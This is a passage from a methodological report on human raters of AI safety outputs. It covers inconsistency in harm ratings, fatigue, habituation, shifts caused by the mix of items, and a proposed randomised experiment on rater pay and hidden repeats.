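The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts were users' requests, without any model's reply. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. In 240 of 673 cases (36%), a person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

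The 36% figure overstates inconsistency because Ghafouri and colleagues expected different ratings for four of the seven pairs. In one of these pairs, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. The average ratings were 28 and 51. Across the four pairs, at least 106 of the 240 differences were in the expected direction, so the 36% includes many raters who noticed a real difference.

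The other three pairs made the same request in different words, according to Ghafouri and colleagues:

| Subject of the request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

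The app pair is the best evidence of wavering, since many people changed their ratings a lot but the averages hardly moved. On the reactor pair, ratings shifted mostly one way. The first wording mentioned ignoring alarms and the second mentioned maximising power output, so people may have thought the first request was worse.

### How filtering changed the majority label

The paper's most striking result for safety is that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The filter used neither exact repeats nor the seven pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and then calculated for each rater and theme:

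inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

Prompts on the same theme don't all deserve similar scores, because Li and colleagues generated variants of each prompt at 11 levels, from benign to clearly harmful. A rater who rightly gives a low score to a cautious question about self-harm and a high score to a request for methods will have a large variance within that theme.

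The ratio also depends on how strict a rater is, even among raters who would repeat every answer exactly. Suppose two such raters score every prompt either 0 or 100. The strict one gives 100 to all ten prompts in a theme and to 90 of the 150 prompts overall. The lenient one gives 100 to only the five worst prompts in the theme and to 30 of the 150 overall. The strict rater's ratio is 0 and the lenient rater's is about 1.7.

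Ghafouri and colleagues found that the half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive, but the example suggests that being permissive could itself raise a rater's ratio.

To see how filtering raters would affect labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each of 150 prompts and took the majority's verdict, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent, lower-ratio half changed the verdict on 17 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the higher-ratio half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The paper doesn't explain how the 18.6% figure was calculated, but the two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If the figure is that total, removing the inconsistent half accounts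 for only 11.3 percentage points of it.

Some of those changes would have happened even if half the raters had been removed at random, and the paper doesn't report how many. Li and colleagues also aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the three middle levels of harm, where a small shift in scores can easily reverse a majority. An ordinary batch with mostly harmless outputs would probably have fewer reversals.

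### Noise or a more lenient group

A filter like this one could remove careless answers or people who sincerely see less harm. Careless raters score harmless prompts too high and very harmful prompts too low, which signal detection theory calls lower sensitivity. Lenient raters give lower scores in general but still rank the worst prompts highest, which it calls a higher threshold. Comparing how the two halves of the pool scored the mildest and most harmful prompts would help distinguish carelessness from leniency, as would asking raters to score the same prompt twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues report neither.

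The 13-point gap by itself fits both explanations. A difference in leniency would produce such a gap, but random answers would also lower a rater's average if most prompts deserved scores above 50.

Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted the inconsistency ratio either, so the filter probably doesn't remove a recognisable demographic group.

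This filter can still remove a point of view. A safety team that applied it would have stricter raters and a higher flag rate for every model it tested, and could easily mistake this for cleaner data.

### Changed answers and missing opinions

Even if a rater answers an exact repeat differently, that doesn't show they have no opinion. The formal model in the paper assumes that people with a real preference will give the same answer almost every time. In signal detection theory, however, a rater with a fixed threshold and good sensitivity will still give different answers on items close to the threshold.

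Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers one reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth using. But showing the same choice twice hardly distinguishes that person from someone with no preference. When choosing between two replies, a rater with no preference changes their answer half the time, and a rater with a 75% preference changes it 37.5% of the time. Over 20 repeats, that is 10 changes on average against 7.5, a difference that chance could easily hide.

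Numerical scores can also change because a rater uses the scale differently from one day to the next. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a greeting might score it 50 one day because it is nothing special, and 100 another day because it has no faults. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way and may have been a slip. If asked whether the greeting was safe, the same person might have said "yes" all three times.

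The paper's classification of the 44 cases doesn't settle the question. Ghafouri and colleagues called a changed score a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category, and they cite this pattern as support for the scheme. That is close to circular, because they classified the cases partly by type of content. They acknowledge that the categories are interpretations and that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can look identical.

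### Averaging one person's answers

A team can also use a second answer to improve the rating itself, by averaging it with the first. How much this helps depends on how similar the errors in the two answers are. If each answer has error variance s² and the errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is

(s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2

With r = 0.6, averaging two answers from the same rater leaves 80% of the original variance. Replacing the second answer with one from another rater whose errors are independent of the first rater's would leave 50%. Averaging k answers from one person leaves r + (1 − r)/k of the variance, so even a hundred answers would leave just over 60%, which is still more than with two independent raters.

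A rater who answers twice makes similar errors both times because both answers come from the same knowledge and the same threshold. Two raters from the same pool will also share some errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging their answers leaves 65% of the error variance of a single answer, which is a larger reduction than asking the first rater again would give.

Psychologists have tested the idea on estimates of facts. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people to guess the same quantities twice and found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging helped more when three weeks passed between the guesses, presumably because people no longer relied on their first answer. Herzog and Hertwig (2009) told people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and then make another. This improved the average more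 than just asking again. A team that wants to measure consistency can't use that instruction, because it encourages people to change their answers.

Safety ratings often have only two possible answers, so if a rater changes from one to the other, the two answers can't be usefully averaged. The team has to decide how to label the item, and that decision sets a threshold. If a rater has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, with independent errors between showings, labelling an item unsafe when the rater flags it at least once gives a hit rate of 0.96 and a false-alarm rate of 0.36. Requiring both answers to be "unsafe" gives 0.64 and 0.04. The team can avoid building either threshold into the labels by sending items with split answers to another rater.

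### Consistent and wrong

If an item has a settled right answer, a rater who gives two different answers to it was wrong at least once. Raters changed 25.6% of their answers on offensive language, so under that assumption at least 12.8% of all their answers were wrong, and their accuracy can't exceed 87.2%.

High consistency doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, because a rater can make the same mistake both times. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models each score 300 answers three times on a 100-point scale. One gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average score from nine people, and were too high by an average of 23 and 10 points. Human raters are unlikely to repeat their scores this exactly, but they can also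 be consistently wrong.

Repeating some golden questions reveals these stable mistakes. A rater who gets the same golden question wrong twice has probably misunderstood the policy or lacks some knowledge, and training may help. A rater who gets it right only once was more likely careless or unsure, and may need more time per item.

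## What changes as raters judge many items

A rater's three-hundredth judgement can differ from the first even if the two items are equally harmful. With practice, raters learn the task. They also get tired, get used to harmful content, and adjust their threshold to the mix of items they are seeing. These four processes affect the hit rate and the false-alarm rate differently:

| Process | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Main change |
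|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | Rises | Falls | Sensitivity rises |
| Tiring | Usually falls | Depends on the answer a tired rater falls back on | Sensitivity falls |
| Getting used to harmful content | Falls | Falls | Threshold rises |
| Adjusting to the mix of items | Moves up or down | Moves the same way | Threshold moves |

Hidden repeats can reveal that answers have drifted, but it takes golden questions of both kinds, safe and unsafe, to tell these patterns apart.

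### Learning the task

The Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues found the largest improvement over time. It ran in several waves with the same pool of crowdworkers. Raters working without AI help got 75.1% of their individual judgements right in the first wave and 82.7% in the third, on the same 1,918 sentences, which is nearly a third fewer mistakes. On the 280 sentences about which the AI fact-checker was least confident, unassisted accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the third.

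As the raters improved, the AI's help became less useful. Its search results and quotations had raised accuracy in the second wave but made no significant difference in the third, when raters without them were slightly more accurate than raters with them had been in the second. Third-wave raters who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than those working alone (70.0% against 74.1%, p = .004). This fuller display had no clear effect in the second wave.

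This may be because raters who are more accurate on their own lose more by adopting the AI's verdicts, which were right on only 60.5% of these sentences. Suppose raters adopt the AI's verdict on three sentences in ten, whatever they would have said themselves. Raters who would otherwise be right 67.3% of the time lose about 2 percentage points of accuracy, and those who would be right 74.1% of the time lose about 4. Anything useful in the AI's quotations could more easily make up for the smaller loss.

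Practice is a plausible cause of the improvement, but the study didn't randomly assign anyone to practise. Jain and colleagues invited the whole pool back for the third wave, and people who found the work easy may have been more likely to return. Some had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, so it's unclear how much practice preceded the gain. Others had used the AI assistant in the second wave and might have learned better ways to search from it, which is closer to training than to practice.

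The waves also took place at different times, and raters completed an average of 25.2 sentences per paid hour in the first wave but 13.0 in the third. The third-wave figure includes three groups with AI help, which slowed people down, so the change for unassisted raters was probably smaller. Still, part of the gain could come from spending longer on each sentence.

Remembering sentences from an earlier wave can't explain much, because a rater who had already judged 42 of the 1,918 sentences would, on average, have seen only about 2% of the later ones before.

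It is also unclear how much practice improved the final labels. In the paper's appendix, the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 84.7% to 85.8%, and the third wave had fewer raters per sentence. Practice may have mostly removed slips that a majority vote was already correcting. But the main text gives 80.6% for the first wave, which would make the gain about five points.

### Learning or a different set of people

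Suppose half of the raters in a pool are right 85% of the time and the other half 65%, for an average of 75%. If 89% of those who return come from the better half, average accuracy in the next wave will be about 83% even if nobody improves. Such extreme selection is unlikely to account for the whole DeepMind gain, but milder selection could account for some of it.

An older study of chatbot safety shows how to separate learning from selection. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, asked crowdworkers to hold 14-turn conversations with a chatbot and try to provoke it into unsafe replies. The workers also marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people later checked the labels. The task mainly required skill at provoking the chatbot rather than judging its output, but the statistical problem is the same. Experienced workers got more unsafe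 replies, either because they had learned how or because people who were good at it kept coming back.

Xu and colleagues used logistic regression, which models the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). For each unsafe or safe reply, their model included how many conversations the worker had done so far and how many they would do in total. The total is the same for a worker's first and last conversations, so it captures lasting differences between workers who stayed and those who left. The running count then captures what changed with experience.

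Both effects were present. By the later checkers' labels, each further conversation a worker had done multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.04, or about 1.5 over ten conversations. Each conversation in a worker's eventual total multiplied the odds by about 1.06, or about 1.8 over ten. Even in their first conversation, workers who went on to do many others provoked unsafe replies more often than workers who stopped after one.

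Workers could have become readier to call replies in their own conversations unsafe, so the later checkers' labels provide a comparison. Both sets of labels rose with the workers' experience at about the same rate (coefficients of 0.03 for the workers' own labels and 0.04 for the checkers'). If the workers had mainly lowered their threshold, their labels should have risen faster than the checkers'.

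The simplest version of this analysis compares each returning rater's results with their own earlier ones. If the people in DeepMind's third wave had already averaged 80% accuracy in the first, learning and changed conditions would account for less than 3 of the 7.6 points. Comparing the first-wave accuracy of raters who returned and raters who didn't would show how strongly returning was related to accuracy.

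### Tiring

Tired raters may read less closely or stop reading some items altogether. The effect on their labels depends on what they do instead. Take a rater with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 who stops reading a quarter of the items, in a batch where 10% are unsafe:

| What the rater does with unread items | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
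| Reads everything | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 26% |
| Answers "safe" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.29 | +0.39 | 20% |
| Guesses at random | 0.73 | 0.28 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 32% |

Sensitivity (d') falls in both cases, but the flag rate can rise or fall. In the middle row, the threshold measure (c) also rises, although the rater still applies the same standard to every item they read. A team that looked only at c would conclude that the rater had become more lenient.

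Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, looked for signs of fatigue in a long labelling project. Three university students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 over about ten weeks. The software recorded the time of every label.

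Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa uses a chance agreement rate of one in five because there were five labels, so pairs of students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the seventh. Kappa fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64.

Over the same period, two of the three students gave the same label to longer runs of consecutive tweets. Their runs averaged 1.4 to 1.5 tweets in training and 1.7 to 1.9 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot" labelling, in which people repeat an answer without thinking.

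Longer runs don't necessarily mean that people had stopped thinking, though. If a rater's labels fall in random order, the average run is about

1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

where pᵢ is the share of items that get label i. The final labels in this dataset were roughly 41% negative, 42% neutral and 15% positive, which gives an average run of about 1.6 even for a fully attentive person. If someone came to use "neutral" for 60% of tweets and "negative" for 30%, the expected run would grow to about 1.9. A change in the mix of tweets or in a student's standards could therefore account for the longer runs.

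This matters even more for safety rating, where most answers are "safe". A rater who flags 26% of items has an expected run of 2.6 identical labels, and one who flags 16% has an expected run of 3.7. A rater whose threshold for flagging rises will therefore look as if they are repeating labels without paying attention. To tell the two apart, a team can shuffle each rater's labels many times within a batch and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

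Labelling speed did not help identify poor labels. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and interpretations. But students who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other could also have been sitting together and talking, even though the software hid their labels from one another.

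Fatigue is hard to isolate here because the later batches had longer gaps between students and overlapped with university tests and deadlines. There were only three students, and without independent reference labels, we can't tell from the fall in agreement whose accuracy fell or by how much. The decline also took place over weeks, so it is weak evidence about whether raters judge worse in the third hour of a single session than in the first.

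The DeepMind study had sessions of an hour or more, but it can't be used to answer that question either. To allow for differences in speed, Jain and colleagues analysed only each person's first 28 ratings in the first and third waves, and the first 42 in the second. They discarded any later ratings, which were the ones most likely to show fatigue. A team studying fatigue should keep every rating and plot hit and false-alarm rates on golden questions against time since the session began.

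### Getting used to harmful content

People usually feel less angry the second time they read a description of something cruel or dishonest. If raters judge harm partly by how upset they feel, familiar harms will seem milder to them, and their threshold for saying "unsafe" will in effect rise.

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants. People judged bad behaviour less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already seen the same description of it. The behaviour ranged from sharing fake news to business misconduct and everyday wrongs. The average difference in laboratory studies of this kind was small, at 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.

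*Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) tested whether the effect survives outside a short laboratory session. For 15 days, participants received five text messages a day with headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a company selling headphones that exploded in a man's ear. They replied to each text with a score for how interesting it was. Some headlines came only once before the final survey and others every day.

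On day 16, a total of 607 people rated 16 headlines for how unethical the behaviour was, from 0 to 100. They had already received half of the headlines, and the other half were new to them. The researchers rotated the headlines among groups, so each one was new to some people and familiar to others. People rated the familiar wrongdoings as less unethical. They also felt less angry about them, and the less anger they felt, the less unethical they judged the behaviour, according to a summary from Vanderbilt University (2023), where the study's first author was a doctoral student.

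More repetition generally led to more lenient judgements. In an earlier experiment by Effron, judgements became more lenient between the first and second reading but not between the second and the sixth. Pillai and colleagues used up to 16 viewings because they expected a logarithmic pattern, in which each doubling of the number of viewings has the same effect. Going from one viewing to two would then change judgements as much as going from eight to sixteen, so most of the change would come early.

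An effect of 2.3 points would make a modest difference to a safety rating. If a rater's impressions of safe items and of unsafe items each have a standard deviation of 25 points on the same scale, a drop of 2.3 points is about 0.09 standard deviations. That would lower a hit rate of 0.80 to about 0.77 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 to about 0.18. In a batch with 10% unsafe items, the flag rate would fall from 26% to about 24%. This is enough to make a comparison between two similar models less reliable, but much smaller than the effects of inattention in the table above.

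These experiments repeated identical descriptions, whereas raters in a single-pass design see many different items. The 2023 experiment can't show whether people also become less sensitive to wrongdoing in general. If two weeks of corporate scandals had made participants more tolerant of all corporate misconduct, their ratings of familiar and new headlines would both have fallen, so comparing the two would not have revealed the change.

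The findings apply more directly to repeat trials. A rater who sees a harmful reply a second time may judge it more leniently because it is familiar, even if their standard for new items hasn't changed. A team that uses repeats to measure drift could mistake this familiarity effect for drift. It can check by comparing the second ratings with ratings from people who first see the same item equally late in the session.

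Repetition also made invented wrongdoings seem truer. This could affect raters who look for misinformation, because several models may produce the same false claim. After reading it several times, a rater may find it familiar enough to accept without checking.

In both papers, people used their own moral standards to rate descriptions of human wrongdoing, not AI outputs. Effron found that the effect disappeared when participants were told to base their judgements on reason instead of emotion. Raters who apply a written policy may therefore be less affected than raters who are asked how harmful something seems. Asking raters to name the rule that an item breaks might reduce the effect somewhat, as long as "safe" answers take just as much work.

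### Adjusting to the mix of items

Raters may also judge each item against others they have recently seen. For example, a rude reply may seem milder after a series of death threats than after a series of recipes.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. In similar experiments, people judged neutral faces to be threatening once threatening faces became rare, and rejected harmless research proposals once unethical ones became rare. The shift occurred even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to resist it. A bonus for keeping a steady standard may therefore fail because people don't notice that their standard is changing.

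If safety raters behave like this, they will understate how much a model has improved. Suppose half of an old model's outputs are unsafe, and a neutral rater with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 flags 50% of them. In a new version, only 10% of outputs are unsafe. With the same threshold, the rater would flag 26%. But if the rater becomes more willing to flag, with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.34, they will flag about 40%. The flag rate then falls by 10 points instead of 24, although the rater's sensitivity is unchanged.

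An accuracy bonus would have the opposite effect, since a rater trying to earn the most should become more reluctant to flag items when unsafe ones are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, offer a way to reconcile the two effects. They found that people became more willing to report a rare target when they got no feedback on their answers, as in the 2018 experiments, but less willing when they did get feedback.

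The feedback raters get could therefore determine whether their threshold rises or falls. In most rating tasks, raters don't learn whether their judgements were right, which would favour a lower threshold when harms are rare. Revealing the result of each golden question might raise the threshold instead, especially if most of those questions contain safe outputs. These predictions extrapolate from experiments on simple visual judgements and research proposals, not AI outputs.

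Habituation and adjustment to the mix both move the threshold, sometimes in opposite directions. As harmful items become rarer, a rater without feedback should become more ready to flag, while any tolerance built up from earlier harmful items would make them less ready. When the mix stays the same, adjustment should level off, but tolerance may keep growing with each new harmful item. A threshold that keeps rising under a constant mix therefore suggests habituation more than adjustment. A tired rater who answers "safe" without reading would show a similar rise in c, but their d' should also fall.

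### When two changes cancel out

Raters can change even when their flag rate stays stable. Suppose raters judge 1,000 replies from a red-teaming exercise, in which people try to provoke a model, and 700 are unsafe. Over several weeks the raters learn to recognise harms they used to miss, but they also grow more tolerant. The table shows each change separately and then both together. The last column shows what the same raters would do with 1,000 ordinary outputs, of which 100 are unsafe.

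| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Flagged, 700 unsafe | Flagged, 100 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 580 | 340 |
| Learning only | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 636 | 228 |
| Habituation only | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.04 | +0.22 | 503 | 269 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.11 | 2.00 | +0.23 | 579 | 177 |

In the red-teaming batch, learning adds 56 flags, and habituation on its own would have removed 77. Together they leave the total almost unchanged, at 579 instead of 580. A team that tracked only the flag rate would miss that d' has nearly doubled and the threshold has risen.

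Accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it rises from 70% to 81%. The raters still miss 22% of unsafe replies, compared with the 16% they would miss without habituation. On a batch of this size, the difference is 42 more harmful replies marked as safe.

When most items are safe, as with the ordinary outputs, learning lowers the flag rate by removing false alarms, and habituation lowers it further. The number of flagged items falls from 340 to 177, so the team could easily conclude that the model had become about twice as safe even if its outputs hadn't changed.

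### Order, breaks and a steady mix

All of these processes do more damage when the order of items is tied to something the team wants to compare. Suppose 10% of each of two models' outputs are unsafe, and raters judge all of model A's outputs before any of model B's. If the raters start with a neutral threshold and later become less willing to flag, with a hit rate of 0.66 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, they will flag 26% of A's outputs and 16% of B's, and B will seem much safer because it was judged second.

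Xu and colleagues recognised a similar problem in their own data. They warn against ranking chatbots by how often each one gave unsafe replies during data collection, because the workers' experience and skill changed over that time. To compare models, they instead had each one reply to the same 180 test conversations.

Giving every rater a different random order, with the models' outputs mixed together, makes such comparisons fair on average. In the example above, if half of each model's outputs come before the change and half after, raters will flag about 21% of both models' outputs. Randomising doesn't stop the drift, so the 21% still depends on how long the raters worked and can't be compared directly with a flag rate from a shorter study. Individual labels are also less consistent, because raters judged some items more strictly than others.

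Random order also lets a team check whether one item affects how raters judge the next. If a borderline reply gets more flags after a harmless item than after a severe one, raters are contrasting neighbouring items. If it gets more flags after an item the rater flagged, they may be repeating their last answer. In a fixed order, every rater sees the reply after the same item, so the team can't make these comparisons.

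Breaks are most likely to help with tiredness. They may do less for habituation, since Pillai and colleagues found the repetition effect even though they spread the headlines over 15 days of ordinary life. Long breaks can also cause problems. In the Setswana project, the students took more and longer breaks in the later batches, when agreement was lowest. Their university workload may explain both, but the pattern suggests that a longer schedule won't necessarily produce better labels. A short review of the guidelines after a long break would at least reduce how much raters forget.

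Keeping the share of unsafe items constant removes one reason for raters' threshold to move during a study. Random order keeps the share only roughly constant. If 10% of all items are unsafe, a block of 50 will contain five on average, but could easily contain anywhere from one to nine. A team can get closer by using an automated judge to sort items into likely safe and likely unsafe groups, then drawing the same number from each group for every block. The judge's mistakes will make the balance imperfect, but they won't affect the final labels as long as raters can't see how it sorted the items.

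Keeping the mix of safe and unsafe items steady within each study doesn't make two studies comparable if their mixes differ. Raters who always see 50% unsafe items may settle on a different threshold from raters who always see 10%, even if both groups are stable. To compare an old model with a much safer new one, the team should have the same raters judge both models' outputs in one shuffled batch. Reusing last year's labels for the old model would save money, but any change in the raters would then look like a difference between the models.

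## Designing an experiment on pay and repetition

A search in October 2026 found no randomised study that varied both pay and repetition while people rated the safety of AI outputs. The closest is a trial that Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) registered as *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*. They plan to give about 3,000 people from Prolific a set of tasks that includes data labelling, and to vary the base pay, the bonus (none, low or high), the tools that discourage chatbot use and the penalties for it. They registered no repeat trials and didn't mention safety ratings. They last updated the entry in May 2026, when the trial was still in development.

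A team that wants to know how pay and repetition affect its raters would therefore have to run its own experiment. The example below uses 300 raters, who each give 40 ratings, and a pay budget of $5,600.

### Three ways to pay, with and without repeats

All raters see the same advertisement, which promises at least $12 for a session of about 80 minutes. After six practice items, software assigns each rater at random to one of three pay groups of 100 and tells them what they will earn:

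- flat pay of $16;
- higher flat pay of $20;
- $12 plus an accuracy bonus of $1.25 for each of eight golden questions answered correctly.

Setting the bonus requires a pilot. If pilot raters catch 75% of unsafe items and wrongly flag 15% of safe ones, they will get 80% of golden questions right when half of those are unsafe. That is 6.4 questions, worth $8, so raters in the bonus group would also earn $20 on average. A rater who guesses would earn $17 on average.

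Many studies can't separate the amount of pay from the conditions attached to it. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowdworkers making decisions with AI help, and 47 of them mentioned both a base payment and a bonus. If a team adds a bonus to its usual pay, raters can earn more and their pay also depends on their answers, so an improvement could come from either change. The fact-checking, emissions and exam experiments described earlier all have this problem.

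Within each pay group, half of the raters see hidden repeats. Each session has 40 positions. Sets A and B have eight items each, and a middle set has 24. Raters in the repeat half see A, then the middle set, then A again in a new order. The other raters see B, then the middle set, then A for the first time. For half of the raters in each group, A and B swap places. At least 24 other items separate the two showings of a repeated item.

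| Comparison | What differs | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Higher flat pay and flat pay | $20 or $16, whatever the answers | Amount |
| Accuracy bonus and higher flat pay | Both average $20, but only the bonus depends on answers | Contingency |
| Repeats and new items in the last eight positions | Whether the rater has seen the item before | Repetition |

The new items separate the effect of repetition from the effects of practice and tiredness, because both halves of the raters judge the same items in the last eight positions and are equally practised and tired by then.

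Each set is one quarter unsafe, so a rater without repeats sees 10 unsafe and 30 safe items. Every item needs a settled reference label. The team can add a few borderline items to see whether the bonus also changes how often raters flag those, but it should exclude them when calculating sensitivity. A larger study should draw several versions of the three sets from a bigger pool, because one odd item among ten unsafe ones can greatly affect the result.

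Forty ratings is a modest session. In *GrandGuard* (2026), a study of chatbot safety for elderly users, each of the 60 Prolific participants labelled 66 or 67 items, half of them unsafe.

### Keeping everything else the same

The advertisement must not mention the higher pay. Otherwise the $20 groups might attract different people, and the comparison would measure recruitment as well as effort. Kuruvila and colleagues want to study recruitment, so they randomise base pay between advertisements and everything else between individuals. A team deciding what pay to advertise would need their approach, because the design here only measures how pay affects people who have already agreed to work.

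All three groups also need the same explanation of what counts as unsafe. A team that offers a bonus will naturally explain "correct" in more detail, which could improve ratings by itself. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), an experiment with 307 people labelling images, found better results when accuracy-based pay came with detailed rules, although the pay and the rules each took more time.

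The groups must work during the same days and use the same form. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters to test whether AI assistance helped them with safety-related tasks. They ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate Prolific studies, and their records don't show that raters were randomly assigned, so they describe the differences between conditions as observational. The large number of judgements makes the averages fairly precise, but a difference between conditions could still come from which people were in each one rather than from the assistance.

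### Why each rater keeps one pay scheme

Switching the bonus on and off from item to item and comparing each rater with themselves would be cheaper, but it works only if the bonus on one item doesn't affect how raters judge the next. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on flat pay and 86% of the time when a bonus covers every item. If the bonus covers a random half of the items, raters may take the same care with all of them and get 83% right on both halves. The measured effect would be zero, even though a bonus on every item would raise accuracy by six percentage points.

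Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, analyse the same problem for professionals, such as doctors, who get recommendations from an algorithm. They show that randomising decision by decision gives biased estimates when people's behaviour adapts. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated exposure.

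Their definitions also apply to a bonus. The immediate effect is the change when a rater first receives the bonus, say at item 33. The habituation effect is the further change if the rater has had it since the start. The two add up to the global effect, which is the difference between always and never having the bonus. If the immediate effect were a gain of five points and the habituation effect a loss of four, the global effect would be a gain of one point. A team that measured only the global effect might dismiss a bonus that worked well for a short time.

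They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the help with people who never had it. For pay, this comparison would show whether raters stay careful after a bonus ends or do less than if they had never had one.

The 300-rater design measures only the global effect. To measure the others, Wang and Baiocchi propose adding groups that start or stop at different times. In this experiment, some raters could switch from flat pay to the bonus after 20 items, and others from the bonus to flat pay. Each new group needs its own raters, so these groups are worth adding only if a team might use a bonus for part of a session.

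### The statistical model

A *mixed-effects logistic model* predicts the log-odds of an "unsafe" answer, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. "Mixed-effects" means that the model estimates the effects of pay and repetition while allowing raters and items to differ. Each variable needs a numerical code:

| Variable | Code |
|---|---|
| T, true status | +0.5 if the item is unsafe, −0.5 if it is safe |
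| A, amount | −2/3 for flat pay, +1/3 for the other two groups |
| C, contingency | +2/3 for the accuracy bonus, −1/3 for the other two groups |
| R, pass | +0.5 for a repeat, −0.5 for a new item in the same positions, 0 in the first 32 positions |

The fractions make each coefficient match one comparison. Flat pay and higher flat pay differ by exactly 1 on A and by nothing on C, while higher flat pay and the bonus differ by exactly 1 on C and by nothing on A. The model is

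log-odds of "unsafe" = β₀ + β₁T + β₂A + β₃C + β₄R
 + T × (β₅A + β₆C + β₇R)
 + R × (β₈A + β₉C)
 + T × R × (β₁₀A + β₁₁C)
 + u + vT + w

The model also includes a single indicator for the last eight positions, with the same interactions as R. This controls for practice and tiredness, including any difference in how the pay groups tire.

| Effect of | Threshold shift | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
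| A higher amount | β₂ | β₅ |
| Making pay depend on accuracy | β₃ | β₆ |
| Seeing the item before | β₄ | β₇ |
| Amount on the effect of repetition | β₈ | β₁₀ |
| Contingency on the effect of repetition | β₉ | β₁₁ |

The coding of T separates the two columns. T's values for safe and unsafe items are equally far from zero, so β₃ is the average change in log-odds across both kinds of item. A positive β₃ means the bonus made raters more willing to flag, so their threshold fell. β₆ shows how much the bonus widened the gap between unsafe and safe items. If T were 0 for safe items and 1 for unsafe ones, β₃ would measure the change in false alarms alone, and a rater who only became more accurate would appear to have raised their threshold.

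If a bonus raises the hit rate from 0.80 to 0.90 and the false-alarm rate from 0.20 to 0.34, as in the first section's example of a threshold shift, the log-odds of flagging rise by 0.81 on unsafe items and 0.72 on safe ones. The average of these increases, 0.77, is the threshold shift, and their difference, 0.09, is the change in sensitivity. If the bonus instead raised the hit rate to 0.85 and lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.15, the threshold shift would be 0 and the change in sensitivity would be 0.70.

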